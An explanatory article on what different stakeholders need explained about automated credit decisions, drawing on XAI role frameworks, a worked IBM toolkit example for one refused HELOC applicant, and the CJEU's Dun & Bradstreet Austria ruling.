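# Different explanations owed to different stakeholders of an automated decision

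## An automated decision and the parties who ask about it

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely shapes, from data about that person. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to screen job applications, and benefits agencies use them to select claims for investigation. Many of these systems use machine learning, so they apply patterns that a training procedure found in records of past cases, rather than rules that people wrote. Such a system can predict well while even its makers struggle to explain a particular decision.

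Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to make these systems understandable to people. Its methods often don't specify an audience, and Suresh, Gomez and colleagues observed in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) that many therefore make most sense to the researchers and developers who build them. Yet a refused applicant, the bank clerk who has to tell them and a regulator looking into the bank may all ask about the same refusal but want to know different things.

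### From the application to the letter

A loan application shows where each party comes in. The applicant fills in a form with her income, rent and debts, and the lender adds her borrowing history from a credit bureau. A model that developers built from the records of earlier borrowers turns these inputs into a score. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its US bank examiners (FDIC, 2024) describes such scores as predictive information about possible delinquency or default, useful both for approving loans and for pricing their risk. The lender then compares the score with a cut-off, the lowest score at which it will lend. If x is the applicant's data, f is the model and c is the cut-off, the basic rule is to approve when f(x) ≥ c and to refuse otherwise (assuming that a higher score means a safer borrower).

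A member of staff may or may not have a real choice about the decision after the score is produced and before the letter is sent. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK, and its *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019) separates two arrangements. In one, the model's output is the decision. In the other, often called a "human in the loop", a person weighs the output alongside other information before deciding. For credit cards, the FDIC (2024) recognises automated approval, judgmental approval and mixtures of the two.

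When staff depart from the score, lenders call the decision an override. *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company FICO, distinguishes high-side overrides, which refuse applicants who scored above the cut-off, from low-side overrides, which approve applicants who scored below it. In both cases the score alone does not explain the outcome, so anyone who wants an explanation also needs the staff member's reasons. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* warns that inconsistent overrides, or a subjective second review without clear guidelines, can lead to unlawful differences in treatment.

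The applicant supplies the data and receives the letter, but she normally sees nothing of what happens in between. The developers did most of their work before she applied, when they chose the training records and the inputs and built f. Managers at the lender, the deploying organisation, set c and decided how far staff may depart from it. The operator, the member of staff who handles her file, sees the output just before it takes effect. An auditor tests the system against a standard, usually by looking at many files together, but has no power to make law or impose penalties. A regulator has those powers. A court comes last, and only if somebody brings a dispute. The people whose old loans went into the training data are at the very start of this chain, and they may well not know it.

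### What counts as an explanation

An explanation artifact is what someone hands over as an explanation, such as a letter, a chart or a log. It can give a local or a global explanation. A local explanation concerns one output for one case, such as "You fell below the cut-off mainly because of two missed payments last year." A global explanation concerns the system's behaviour across all cases, such as "Missed payments lower scores more than anything else on the form." A global explanation can be true without showing why a particular applicant was rejected, since that applicant may have no missed payments but too much debt.

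A feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as "missed payments, −45 points; income, +10; years at current address, +5." Anyone can read these numbers off a simple points-based scorecard, but for a more complicated model, software has to estimate them, often by fitting a surrogate. A surrogate is a simpler, more readable model that imitates the complicated one, either around a single case or across all of them. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, point out that developers of surrogates generally tolerate some disagreement with the original model even on data they have already observed, and that different methods can yield incompatible descriptions of the same model. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the system does, and an explanation can be easy to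 read but have low fidelity.

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Suresh and colleagues give a typical one: "Had your income been $3000 higher, you would have received the loan." In symbols, it gives another set of data x′, usually close to x, for which f(x′) ≥ c. Often many such sets exist, so somebody has to choose which one goes into the letter. A prototype explanation shows similar past cases and how the system or the lender classed them, for example, "We also classed the three past applicants most like you as high risk."

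The applicant cannot learn from any of these whether the refusal was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), discussing how law handles reason-giving, treats an explanation as the main reasons or factors that led to a decision. A justification also sets out why the decision is right and just, so an explanation is part of a justification. Suppose a feature attribution shows, with perfect fidelity, that the applicant's postcode lowered her score by thirty points. She now knows how her score arose, but not whether a lender may count postcodes at all or whether the managers put the cut-off in the right place. Those are questions about f and c, and no amount of detail about f(x) will answer them.

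The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* makes a similar distinction between outcome-based explanations, which cover what happened in a particular decision, and process-based ones, which cover how an organisation governed the system through design and deployment. A lender that wants to defend a refusal as well as explain it will also need material on the process, such as evidence that somebody tested the model for discrimination before it went into use.

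### Six roles around one system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that it makes little sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without specifying to whom. They defined explainability as the level to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and transparency as the level to which it provides information about its internal workings and training data. Interpretability depends on the person, because it is the level to which that person gains and can use the information that explanations and transparency provide. A bank could publish its entire source code without helping a refused applicant understand the decision, or it could keep the model secret and still tell her exactly which two debts led to the refusal.

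They then set out six roles. Creators are the system's owners, who hold its intellectual property, and its implementers, who build it. They want it to perform better, which may mean making it more accurate, efficient or safe, or less biased, and both explainability and transparency help them. Operators give the system its inputs and receive its outputs. They want to ask it the right question so that they can pass useful information to executors, who make the decisions that the system informs. Executors want to decide well, by standards that depend on their own purposes. Reasons for outputs help both operators and executors. Information about the internals helps operators who need it to frame good queries, but is of little use to executors who never interact with the system.

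Decision-subjects are the people a decision affects. They want to know why the decision turned out as it did, perhaps out of curiosity, to challenge it, or to do better next time. A loan applicant wants to know what to change to lower her risk score. Her goal can conflict with the lender's, since the lender may fear that applicants who understand the system will game it.

Data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the system. (European data protection law uses the term more broadly, for anyone whose personal data an organisation handles, including the applicant.) In that role they see no outputs, so only transparency is useful to them. A past borrower who is considering asking for her records to be deleted might want to know what deletion would do. A nearest-neighbour model would change immediately because it uses the stored cases directly, while a neural network would stay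 the same until someone retrained it.

Examiners test, audit or investigate the system, and they need both explainability and transparency. Those who investigate past decisions also need the lender to have stored each explanation with its decision, or the system to be able to reproduce it exactly. Tomsett and colleagues note that this could be very costly when a model keeps updating during use.

In their loan example, the lender's customer-facing employees are the operators. Its higher-ranking employees are the executors because they set the business logic, even though a clerk gives the applicant the result. The applicant is the decision-subject, earlier applicants are data-subjects, and staff of the financial regulator or ombudsman are examiners. One party can hold several roles. A lender that built its own model is both a creator and an executor, and a former borrower who applies for a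 second loan is both a data-subject and a decision-subject.

The roles are harder to assign in the medical example. A doctor enters a patient's data into a system that suggests a diagnosis or possible treatments, then discusses these with the patient. The doctor is the operator, and also seems to be the executor, since the doctor chooses what to recommend and would answer for it to a professional body. But the patient has the final say over treatment, which makes the patient an executor as well as the decision-subject. If the patient is a child, a parent may take over as executor. Tomsett and colleagues report that they debated this. The difficulty seems to lie in the executor role, which combines the power to choose with responsibility for the choice. In a bank, senior staff usually have both, but in a consulting room they can belong to two different people.

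### Five classes of stakeholder

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) found more than 100 publications that propose explainability as a way to serve some interest. They sorted these interests, which they call desiderata, among five classes of people. Users, such as loan officers, want a usable system and a good sense of when to trust it. Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to improve its performance. Affected parties, such as loan applicants, want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers, who decide where to use a system, want people to accept it and the law to permit it. Regulators want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable when one causes harm.

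The two schemes divide up the loan case as follows.

| Party in the loan case | Tomsett and colleagues | Langer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Decision-subject | Affected party |
| Clerk who handles the file | Operator | User |
| Managers who set the lending rules | Executor | Deployer, if they also chose the system |
| Team that built the model | Creator | Developer |
| Past borrowers in the training data | Data-subject | No class of their own |
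| Auditor | Examiner | No class of their own |
| Financial regulator | Examiner | Regulator |

The later scheme, by Langer and colleagues, adds the deployer. This category fits a bank that buys its model from a vendor and decides to use it. The scheme omits the past borrower and has no obvious category for the auditor. Neither scheme has a category for a court that hears the applicant's complaint. Judges appear in both, but as people who consult a risk score before they rule. The closest example is a military one, where Tomsett and colleagues classify jurors as examiners if they sit on a tribunal that may later scrutinise an order to engage a target.

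Langer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested little of this. Most of the publications only asserted that explanations would serve the interest in question. Where a publication did not say whose interest it was, Langer and colleagues assigned it themselves, mostly by common sense. The lists are therefore better evidence of what researchers expected people to want than of what people want.

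They also draw a sound distinction between the substantial side of a desideratum such as fairness, which is whether the system is fair, and the epistemic side, which is whether a person can tell. Explanations mainly help with the epistemic side. A good explanation may convince a loan applicant that the lender treated her unfairly without getting her the loan.

### Whether role predicts need

Both schemes allow for overlap, and Langer and colleagues grant that a novice developer may want something different from an expert one. Suresh and colleagues raise a deeper objection, arguing that role schemes conflate what a person knows with what a person needs. "Executor" covers both doctor and patient because each decides something, though the two could hardly use the same explanation. An auditor without a developer's training might want to inspect individual cases and inputs as closely as a developer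 does. Needs also change as people get used to a system, so a clerk who has used it for three years will ask different questions from a new one. Some goals aren't tied to a particular role, since a lawyer, a judge or an activist may want to contest a refusal as much as the applicant does. They think schemes that rank people from novice to expert are no better, because a single scale leaves out what people have learned from lived experience.

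They describe a person by type of knowledge and the context in which it applies, rather than by role. Knowledge may be formal (the theory in textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience and values). The context may be machine learning, the data domain (here, lending) or the milieu (the surroundings and the wider society). That makes nine combinations, and one person can have several. An applicant may have no formal knowledge of machine learning but a great deal of personal knowledge of what it is like to seek credit in her part of town.

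A separate list then sorts needs into three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The middle level has seven objectives, including debugging the model, complying with regulations and contesting a decision. The bottom level has five concrete tasks. One task can serve several objectives. For example, assessing how reliable a given prediction was helps a clerk decide how much weight to put on it, and may give an applicant the evidence she needs to contest the decision.

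Suresh and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a mortgage applicant from a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders historically withheld credit, largely on racial lines. A scheme that classifies her only as a decision-subject might offer her the counterfactual about earning $3000 more. They object that this puts the burden on her to change, when a warning that the algorithm may be discriminating would help her fight the rejection. They also consider an explanation of a lending model incomplete if it leaves out how policies such as redlining shaped the data. That is a lot to require in a refusal letter, and it moves from explaining the output towards judging it.

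The researchers tested the framework by using it to code 58 papers, with at least two of them working on each paper. Every category appeared more than once, which suggests that the vocabulary covers what researchers write about. The coding also revealed a gap, since debugging or improving a model appeared in 21 papers and contesting a decision in only 7. It does not show that knowledge and goals predict what people ask for any better than roles do, because the researchers read papers and did not question applicants or clerks.

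Two studies from 2026 did question people. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end-users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers about generative AI, which is a different setting from loan refusals. All three groups put accuracy and privacy first, much as Suresh and colleagues would expect. The answers changed with the task. The share of builders who put at least one governance feature, such as independent audits or training data information, in their top three rose from 56% when the scenario was a low-stakes question to a chatbot to 77% when it was a choice between models for procurement. Policymakers' choices barely changed in their high-stakes scenario, which still asked them to judge a chatbot's answer and not to make a regulatory decision.

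Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers for *From Tool to Agent*. Among clinicians in the same role, experts wanted brief signals to check against their own judgement, while trainees wanted the reasoning spelled out, and the software did not distinguish between them. This supports critics of tailoring explanations to roles. But the five bank workers in the study, whose automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans outright, had needs that came from their position between the system and the customer. They needed reasons and possible next steps that they could pass on. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said of the customers. Sixteen interviews are enough to show that both patterns occur, but not how common either is.

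A person's role, then, is a good guide to their duties and powers, but a poor one to how technical an explanation should be or what form it should take. A refused applicant who builds credit models for a living could follow all of the lender's technical documentation, but she has no access to it, and the lender legally owes her the same reasons as any other refused applicant. A regulator who has never trained a model may be able to demand that documentation. Developers can retrain the model and managers can move the cut-off, while a clerk can override a score only if the managers allow it.

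Two of the branch managers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed described customers whose bankruptcies resulted from medical-insurance events or natural disasters. The managers' professional experience suggested that the system's decision did not fully reflect these customers' circumstances. They had few ways to record an exception or change the result, but they still had to explain the refusal.

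## A worked example: one refused credit application explained to three audiences

In 2019 IBM Research released AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit for explaining models, with a tutorial that explains credit decisions to three kinds of people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) gives the reasoning behind it. The paper considers the refused applicant, a loan officer who wants to check whether a recommendation is justified, and a bank executive who wants some assurance that the model is reasonable in most cases. The tutorial replaces the executive with a data scientist who vets the model before deployment. The data scientist gets general rules for how the model decides, the loan officer similar past cases, and the applicant a set of changes that would have reversed the decision.

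This section follows one refused applicant, number 1272, through the explanations for all three audiences. The tutorial shows what the software produces, but it is not evidence that the explanations help anyone. No loan officers or customers took part, and IBM's researchers wrote the reactions attributed to them.

### The data and the applicant

FICO released the 10,459 anonymised records for a public contest on explainable models. Each record concerns a home equity line of credit, which lets a homeowner borrow against the part of the house's value that no mortgage or other loan covers. It has 23 inputs from the borrower's credit report and one outcome. The outcome is Bad if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments at any point in the two years after opening the account, and Good otherwise. Models learn to predict the outcome, and the imagined lender approves the applicants its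 model classes as Good.

All 10,459 people in the data actually received their credit lines, between March 2000 and March 2002, according to Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), who used the same data in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*. Applicant 1272 would have been refused if a lender had followed the model. Davis and colleagues add that the dataset was resampled to have roughly equal numbers of Good and Bad borrowers, although defaults are rare in practice. OpenML's *FICO-HELOC-cleaned* (2023), which omits the empty records, has 9,871 rows, 52% of them Bad. A model that classed everybody as Bad would therefore be right 52% of the time, which is the baseline for the accuracy figures below.

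Applicant 1272 has an external risk estimate of 65. This is a summary score, similar to a credit score, where higher is better and the average is 72. The applicant has 17 satisfactory accounts, meaning credit agreements with on-time payments, and their accounts are 52 months old on average. The report shows five credit inquiries in the last six months. Their revolving burden is 57%, meaning they owe 57% of the combined limit on their credit cards and similar accounts. None of their accounts has ever been delinquent.

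### The data scientist's rules

The simpler of the data scientist's two models is a Boolean rule. It classes an applicant as Bad if either of these clauses is true:

- the risk estimate is 75 or less and there are 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts;
- the risk estimate is 72 or less and there are more than 17 satisfactory accounts.

The rule was right for 69.7% of the test applications. Applicant 1272, with an estimate of 65 and 17 accounts, meets the first clause. An estimate above 75 would reverse the result on its own. With one more satisfactory account, an estimate above 72 would be enough. An extra account alone would not change the result, because the applicant would then meet the second clause instead of the first.

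The number of accounts only matters for people with an estimate of 73, 74 or 75. Everyone below that range fails and everyone above it passes, so the rule is close to a single cut-off. Davis and colleagues got 70.7% accuracy on the same data by refusing everyone with an estimate below 72. This finding is of somewhat limited use to a data scientist, because the estimate is itself a condensed measure of credit risk and the dataset doesn't include its formula. Davis and colleagues concede that the estimate may not be an interpretable input.

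*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes how to learn such rules. The software first turns each numerical input into yes-or-no conditions at a few thresholds. The tutorial uses nine thresholds for the risk estimate, including 69, 72, 75 and 78, so the rule could not use a cut-off of 74. The software then chooses clauses from an enormous number of combinations. Each Bad borrower whom no clause catches adds one penalty point, and each Good borrower adds one point for every clause that catches them. A clause's complexity is one plus its number of conditions, and the rule's total complexity must stay within a set limit.

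There are too many possible clauses to list, so the method, column generation, starts with a handful. It solves an easier version of the problem in which the rule can include fractions of clauses, and uses that solution to score clauses it has not yet considered. A clause is worth adding if its score, G − M + λk, is negative. G is the number of Good borrowers the clause would wrongly catch, M is the total weight of the Bad borrowers it would catch, k is its complexity and λ is the weight given to complexity. The current solution determines λ and the borrowers' weights. The software adds such clauses and solves again until it finds no more. The toolkit contains only a faster, approximate version of this search, which penalizes complexity instead of limiting it. According to the tutorial, the full version gives slightly more complex rules with an accuracy close to 72%.

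IBM entered a rule model of this type in FICO's contest and won first place for the highest score in an empirical evaluation. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring. Data scientists with domain knowledge saw explanations without the model's predictions and tried to work out what the model would predict. Accuracy made up 70% of the score and speed 30%. This is some evidence that people can follow rules of this kind, but the contest rule was different (two clauses of three conditions each), and the evaluation involved neither loan officers nor applicants.

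The data scientist's other model is a logistic rule regression, a method described in *Generalized Linear Rule Models* (Wei, Dash and colleagues, 2019). It gives each condition a weight instead of letting one clause decide the outcome. The probability of Good is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a constant plus 36 weighted terms. Some terms are true-or-false conditions, such as "average account age is 52 months or less", and others are numerical inputs on a standardised scale. Column generation again finds the promising conditions. The model uses 14 of the 23 inputs and was right 72.6% of the time.

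This model uses details about applicant 1272 that the two-clause rule leaves out. It has four thresholds for average account age, 52, 61, 76 and 84 months, and subtracts from z for each one that the applicant's average does not exceed. The applicant's average is exactly 52 months, so all four deductions apply, for a total of 0.77. One more month would remove the largest deduction, 0.43, and multiply the odds of Good by about 1.5. More inquiries and a higher revolving burden also lower z, with weights of −0.46 and −0.55 per standard deviation, both among the six largest in the model. The tutorial doesn't give this model's probability for applicant 1272, so we don't know whether the applicant would have passed or failed.

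A data scientist can plot the effect of each input and ask a lending expert whether the curves make sense. IBM's team did this and found roughly what they expected, plus a few oddities to investigate, such as the borrowers who owed more than their credit limits. These plots are reasonable for vetting a model but would be of little use to a loan officer deciding a single application.

### The loan officer's five cases

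For the officer, IBM's team switched to another model, a small neural network with one hidden layer of ten units and 262 adjustable numbers. It was right 72.2% of the time. It gave applicant 1272 a score of 0.41 for Bad and −0.39 for Good, so it classed the application as Bad.

The officer gets a prototype explanation, a set of five past cases that the network also classed as Bad. The method for choosing them is ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, designed to represent one set of data by a few weighted examples from another. Here the set to represent is a single applicant. Let sⱼ be the similarity between past case j and the applicant, and Kᵢⱼ the similarity between cases i and j. ProtoDash looks for a few cases, with weights w that cannot be negative, that make this quantity as large as possible:

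Σ wⱼsⱼ − ½ Σ Σ wᵢwⱼKᵢⱼ

The first part rewards cases that resemble the applicant, and the second penalises cases that duplicate one another. Finding the best possible set would take too long, so ProtoDash picks one case at a time, beginning with the case most similar to the applicant. After each pick it recalculates all the weights, then takes the case with the largest value of sⱼ − Σ wᵢKᵢⱼ, which is its similarity to the applicant minus its weighted similarity to the cases already chosen. In the tutorial it stops at five cases, and the software rescales the weights to add up to 1.

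| | Applicant 1272 | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | – | 0.782 | 0.082 | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.014 |
| External risk estimate | 65 | 73 | 61 | 64 | 55 | 0 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 19 | 5 | 2 | 18 | 1 |
| Average account age (months) | 52 | 53 | 32 | 13 | 100 | 383 |
| Inquiries in six months | 5 | 0 | 1 | 66 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolving burden | 57% | 31% | 232% | 65% | 84% | 0% |
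| Accounts never delinquent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |

IBM's team prefer this method to a plain search for the nearest cases because it can find different reasons for refusal, such as too few accounts in one case and too much debt in another. The table shows that variety, but mostly in cases with very little weight. Case E appears to be someone with one account, opened 383 months ago, and its risk estimate of 0 probably stands for a missing value.

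Case A carries 78% of the weight in the explanation, but it is an odd precedent. That borrower had a higher risk estimate than applicant 1272, more satisfactory accounts, no recent inquiries and a much lower revolving burden. The explanation doesn't include the reason the network classed case A as Bad, which an officer would reasonably want to know.

The officer in IBM's story notices that the applicant belongs to a group of rejected applicants "with similar deliquency [sic] behavior", concludes that the applicant poses a similar risk, and refuses. But the applicant and case A both have no delinquencies on record. According to the data's description, a higher share of accounts without delinquency goes with a lower risk, so this similarity is no reason to refuse either of them.

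The similarity scores that accompany the cases can also mislead. For each input, the tutorial divides the gap between the applicant and a case by the spread of that input among the five cases. Case C has 66 inquiries, which makes the spread very wide, so the applicant, with five inquiries, and case A, with none, get a similarity of 0.83 out of 1 on that input.

A more basic limit is that ProtoDash searched only among cases that the network classed as Bad, so the officer's table could not have included a nearly identical applicant to 1272 whom the network approved. "Bad" in the table is also the network's prediction, not a record of what the borrower went on to do, and Case A may have paid every instalment on time. An officer who read the table as a list of past defaulters would be using the network's own predictions as evidence that it was right about applicant 1272.

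The cases are also other people's credit records. Using them does little harm when the data is public and anonymised, but a bank would be using its own customers' files. An officer may be entitled to see those files, but could hardly show them to the applicant to explain the refusal.

### The customer's list of changes

The customer gets a contrastive explanation. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, took the idea partly from medicine. A doctor may diagnose flu rather than pneumonia because a patient has a cough and fever but no chills. The chills are a pertinent negative, something that must be absent for the conclusion to hold. For the refused customer, it is whatever was missing from the file that would have led to approval. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) treats finding a pertinent negative as equivalent to finding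 a counterfactual explanation.

The method starts from the applicant's data and looks for a change δ, with one entry for each input, that makes the following as small as possible:

a · L(δ) + β Σ|δⱼ| + Σ δⱼ²

L is the network's score for Bad minus its score for Good after the change. It stops falling once Good leads by a set margin (0.2 in the tutorial). The sum of absolute values, Σ|δⱼ|, pushes most entries to exactly zero, so the customer hears about only a few inputs. The squares discourage large changes. The software tries several values of a, the weight given to flipping the decision relative to keeping the change small. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow a fourth term that keeps the altered file close to realistic ones, but the tutorial omits it.

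For applicant 1272 the software changed three inputs and left the other twenty alone:

| Input | Actual value | Value needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | 65 | 80.84 | +15.84 |
| Average account age (months) | 52 | 65.62 | +13.62 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 17 | 21.40 | +4.40 |

With all three changes, the network's scores become −0.17 for Bad and 0.24 for Good, so it classifies the application as Good. The lead is about 0.41, twice the margin required in the search, although any lead would be enough for a Good classification. The software also tried changes that put Good ahead by only about 0.1, but rejected them because they fell short of the margin. The applicant could therefore probably qualify with somewhat less change than the explanation specifies.

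The list leaves out the five inquiries and the 57% revolving burden, though the network may still have used them. In this method a pertinent negative can only raise an input, never lower it, so the software could not have suggested fewer inquiries or less card debt, however much either would have helped. Those are arguably the two things an applicant can do most about, by paying down balances and not applying for credit for a few months.

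The changes the list does contain are hard to act on. The risk estimate is a summary that somebody else calculates, so the applicant can't directly raise it by 16 points. The other two changes conflict. To get past 21.4 satisfactory accounts, the applicant needs five more. If all five were new, they would lower the average age of the applicant's accounts from 52 months to about 41, and it would then take two years to reach 66. The altered file also has 21.4 satisfactory accounts out of a total of 19. Davis and colleagues, who drew up a list of constraints with FICO's staff, count that as a violation, though the raw data contain the same kind of error (case D has 18 satisfactory accounts out of 11). For their own applicants, they generated several alternative sets of changes under such constraints.

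IBM's plain-language version introduces an error by stating that approval would have required the loan application to be "on file" for about 66 months. The figure refers to the average age of the customer's credit accounts, as the data scientist's part of the same tutorial correctly states. A customer who took the plain-language version literally would think the bank wanted them to wait five and a half years for a decision.

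The contrastive method can also produce pertinent positives, the smallest set of values already in the file that would be enough to keep the decision the same. These might have shown applicant 1272 what the refusal was based on. But IBM's team computed them only for an approved applicant, who would still have been approved if their average account age had been 4 months instead of 65.

### Three audiences, more than one model

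| Audience | What they get | Model behind it | Bearing on applicant 1272 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Two-clause rule | Boolean rule (69.7%) | Approval with an estimate above 75, or above 72 with one more account |
| Data scientist | 36 weighted terms | Logistic rule model (72.6%) | No decision given; account age, inquiries and card debt all matter |
| Loan officer | Five similar cases | Neural network (72.2%) | Refusal, as for a borrower with an estimate of 73 and 19 accounts |
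| Customer | Three changes | The same neural network | Approval with an estimate of about 81, older accounts and more of them |

Some of these differences arise because the audiences asked different questions, and others because the explanations describe different models. The officer and the customer both get explanations of the neural network. The data scientist's rules are separate models, which IBM's team trained on the borrowers' repayment outcomes rather than on the network's decisions. The rules therefore don't summarize the network, and the tutorial doesn't report how often they agree with it.

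Case A shows that the data scientist's Boolean rule and the network can disagree. The case has an estimate of 73 and 19 satisfactory accounts, so neither clause of the rule applies and the rule would approve it. Yet it is the officer's main precedent for refusing applicant 1272. Suppose the data scientist told the officer that an estimate of 73 and one more account would be enough, and the officer passed this on. The customer could then meet both conditions and the network could still refuse the application.

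In their 2019 paper, Arya and colleagues at IBM suggested avoiding this problem by training the Boolean rule on the predictions of the complex model already in use, which would make the rule a surrogate. The data scientist could then measure the rule's fidelity by counting how often it agreed with the model. The tutorial skips this step, perhaps because it was meant to demonstrate several methods, not document one lender's system. If a real lender copied the tutorial, its data scientist would approve one model while its staff and customers dealt with another.

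Accuracy did not require separate models either. The logistic rule model classified nine more of the 2,468 test applications correctly than the neural network did. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) went further and used a single readable model of the same data for several purposes. The model sorts the 23 inputs into ten groups, such as delinquency and the age of accounts, gives each group its own risk score and combines the ten scores. Its accuracy was 73.8%, the highest in the paper's comparison, although many of the other models came close. Davis and colleagues later got 74.1% from it and 74.75% from their best neural network, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

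Chen and colleagues used this one model to produce a list of an applicant's main risk factors, a set of similar past cases and short rules that fit the model's past predictions. One rule covered an applicant and 700 earlier cases, all of which the model had classed as high-risk. Several explanations are easier to keep consistent when they all come from the same model. FICO's experts gave the work an award, but like IBM's tutorial it demonstrates what is possible and includes no trial on applicants.

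An auditor could not tell from the rules, the five cases or the three changes whether the lender refused women more often than men, or wrongly refused them more often. The auditor would need decisions and repayment outcomes by group. The tutorial reports only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate wrongful refusals from wrongful approvals. Davis and colleagues, who call IBM's demonstration incomplete and add regulators to the list of audiences, report the two errors separately. Their best network wrongly classed 28% of the reliable borrowers as bad risks and 22% of the unreliable ones as good. They could not break those figures down by race, religion or gender because FICO's data include none of the three.

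## What the affected person needs explained

The three changes in applicant 1272's explanation show only what would have had to be different for the lender to approve the loan. A refused applicant may also want to understand the decision, look for a mistake in it or challenge it, and each of these requires different information.

### Four uses of an explanation

Someone who only wants to understand why a lender refused her needs to know which few inputs counted most against her and roughly how the lender decides. A feature attribution can identify those inputs if the lender puts the numbers into words, and a sentence or two of global explanation can cover the rest. This information is worth having even if she doesn't act on it.

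To find an error, a loan applicant needs to see her file so she can compare the lender's figures with her own payslips and statements. She also needs any figures the system calculated from the file, such as a debt-to-income ratio, because the system can miscalculate from correct data. A list of recorded values hardly explains the decision, but no attribution or counterfactual can fully replace that list.

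To challenge a decision, a person needs a ground that a reviewer would take seriously, such as a wrong figure, a factor the lender may not use, or a circumstance the model couldn't take into account. A counterfactual explanation can provide such a ground if it changes only a forbidden factor ("you would have got the loan if you were a man"). A prototype explanation can too, if it includes a similar applicant whom the lender approved. The five cases for applicant 1272 didn't include one.

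Researchers call the last use, getting a better result next time, recourse. It requires a counterfactual that contains only changes the applicant can make. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactuals often treat inputs as independent when they aren't, so they can ignore the effect of income on savings. Applicant 1272's list treated new accounts and average account age as independent in the same way. Recourse also depends on the lender still using much the same model when she reapplies.

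Huang and Grote distinguish sharply between recourse and contesting a decision. Recourse concerns a future decision and presupposes that the past one was sound. Someone who contests a decision suspects that it wasn't, and the lender may prefer that she never finds out. The useful inputs for recourse are ones she can change, such as savings, while those for a discrimination claim tend to be ones she can't, such as race or age. On their account, the information doesn't have to prove her case, because showing a serious possibility of error is enough to warrant a review.

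### CK and the €10 phone contract

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), which sets out what an affected person in the EU can ask to have explained.

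Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

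A lender can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every score without reviewing it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be meaningful. It also describes the 2023 SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A scoring company such as D&B can therefore owe an explanation even when another business sent the refusal.

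CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose information about the logic. D&B challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from saying more than it already had. It had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the court held that this was not enough to show her how D&B had arrived at the score, and the decision became final. D&B still added nothing. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, nevertheless decided that D&B had complied, so CK went to court again.

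The Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what D&B would have to hand over. The expert said D&B would have to provide at least the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which it gave different data the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the other information.

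The Vienna court had good reason to want D&B's explanation checked, because there were clear signs that it was false. The information D&B gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The Court first considered the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful" or "relevant", and others stress the importance of the information or how easy it is to understand. The Court read these meanings as complementary. It then considered the right's main purpose, which is to let people state their view and contest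 the decision under Article 22. They can't do that properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

Handing over the algorithm fails this test because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", though the release isn't binding. For a case like CK's, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, but it didn't require one.

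The court treats errors in the data separately. The right to check that personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data themselves. That right extends to data an organisation generates about someone, so CK could also use it to get the profile the phone operator had relied on. D&B would then have to explain why that profile's result differed from the favourable result it had reported to her.

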